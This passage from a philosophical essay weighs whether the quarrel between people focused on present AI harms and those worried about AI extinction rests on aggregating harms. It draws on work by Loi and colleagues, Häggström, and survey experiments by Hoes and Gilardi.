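But these objections are mostly about future people and rights, and leave out the eight billion people already alive. Suppose the 1 per cent chance were a real risk of extinction and we could remove it. Each living person would gain about 146 days of life in expectation, far more than most people lose to any single faulty chatbot. Someone who compared claims one at a time would have to take that gain seriously, even without multiplying it by the number of people.

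Loi and colleagues can resist this conclusion because they don't trust the 1 per cent. They point out that estimates of when AI will match human abilities are experts' personal judgments, not observed frequencies. They also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, they describe how human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might make it harder for countries to cooperate, until nobody could deal with a threat to humanity's survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI that pursues the wrong goals. Their disagreement is about what is likely to happen, and someone who added up harms without limit could make the same argument.

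Refusing to add up harms wouldn't automatically favour the present-harm camp's concerns, either. A man who loses his job or spends days in jail because of a faulty system has a strong claim. But misinformation may do very little to most people who see it, and the carbon emissions from a data centre do little to any one person. Campaigners who want governments to treat those as serious problems usually have to appeal to totals, or to the loss of something everybody shares.

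In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), who mostly sympathizes with those concerned about extinction, writes that the most obvious feature of their quarrel with those who focus on present harms is competition for attention and resources. Perhaps an even more important issue, he says, is whether the risk of extinction is real. He does not attribute the quarrel to a disagreement about adding up harms. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic, who called the risk a "ghost story". He says there is a strong case for spending the money on something else if she is right, but that it is a mistake to tell people to stop talking about the risk if she is wrong. He had expected the two sides to be equally hostile, but finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from those who focus on present harms.

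Researchers can test whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms, and Häggström cites two early attempts. Grunewald found that after open letters about AI catastrophe attracted wide publicity in spring 2023, attention and resources for work on present harms seemed to rise over the rest of the year. Other things changed in the same period, so this doesn't show that the letters helped. In an experiment by Friedrich, people became more supportive of dealing with present harms after reading about the dangers of advanced AI.

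*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more throughout.

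This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in the minds of people who have just read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about money and political influence, the main resources Loi and colleagues have in mind. They report that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on keeping AI's goals in line with ours. A foundation can't spend the same dollar on both problems, even if its staff care about both. The experiments also don't show whether participants add up harms, since people can worry about two things without ranking them.

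The dispute is also about who should be held to account. Loi and colleagues argue that a focus on superintelligence suits AI companies, because they can look responsible by funding safety research while escaping blame for the harm their products do now. They want parliaments and affected communities to decide what kinds of AI get built. These arguments do not depend on whether harms to different people add up. The charge against the companies' focus does not fit some members of the extinction camp well, however. Häggström notes that many people in AI safety now think developers may have to slow down, which would threaten the companies' business far more than funding research does.

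If refusing to add were the main cause of the dispute, people's views on aggregation should predict whether they prioritize present harms or extinction. No study discussed here has tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Someone who adds without limit will still want to work on present harms if they think the chance of extinction is practically zero. If someone who never adds thinks a government could cut everyone's risk of dying by ten percentage points, they may well rank extinction near the top. Views on adding matter most when the probability of extinction is small or most of the victims would live in the distant future.
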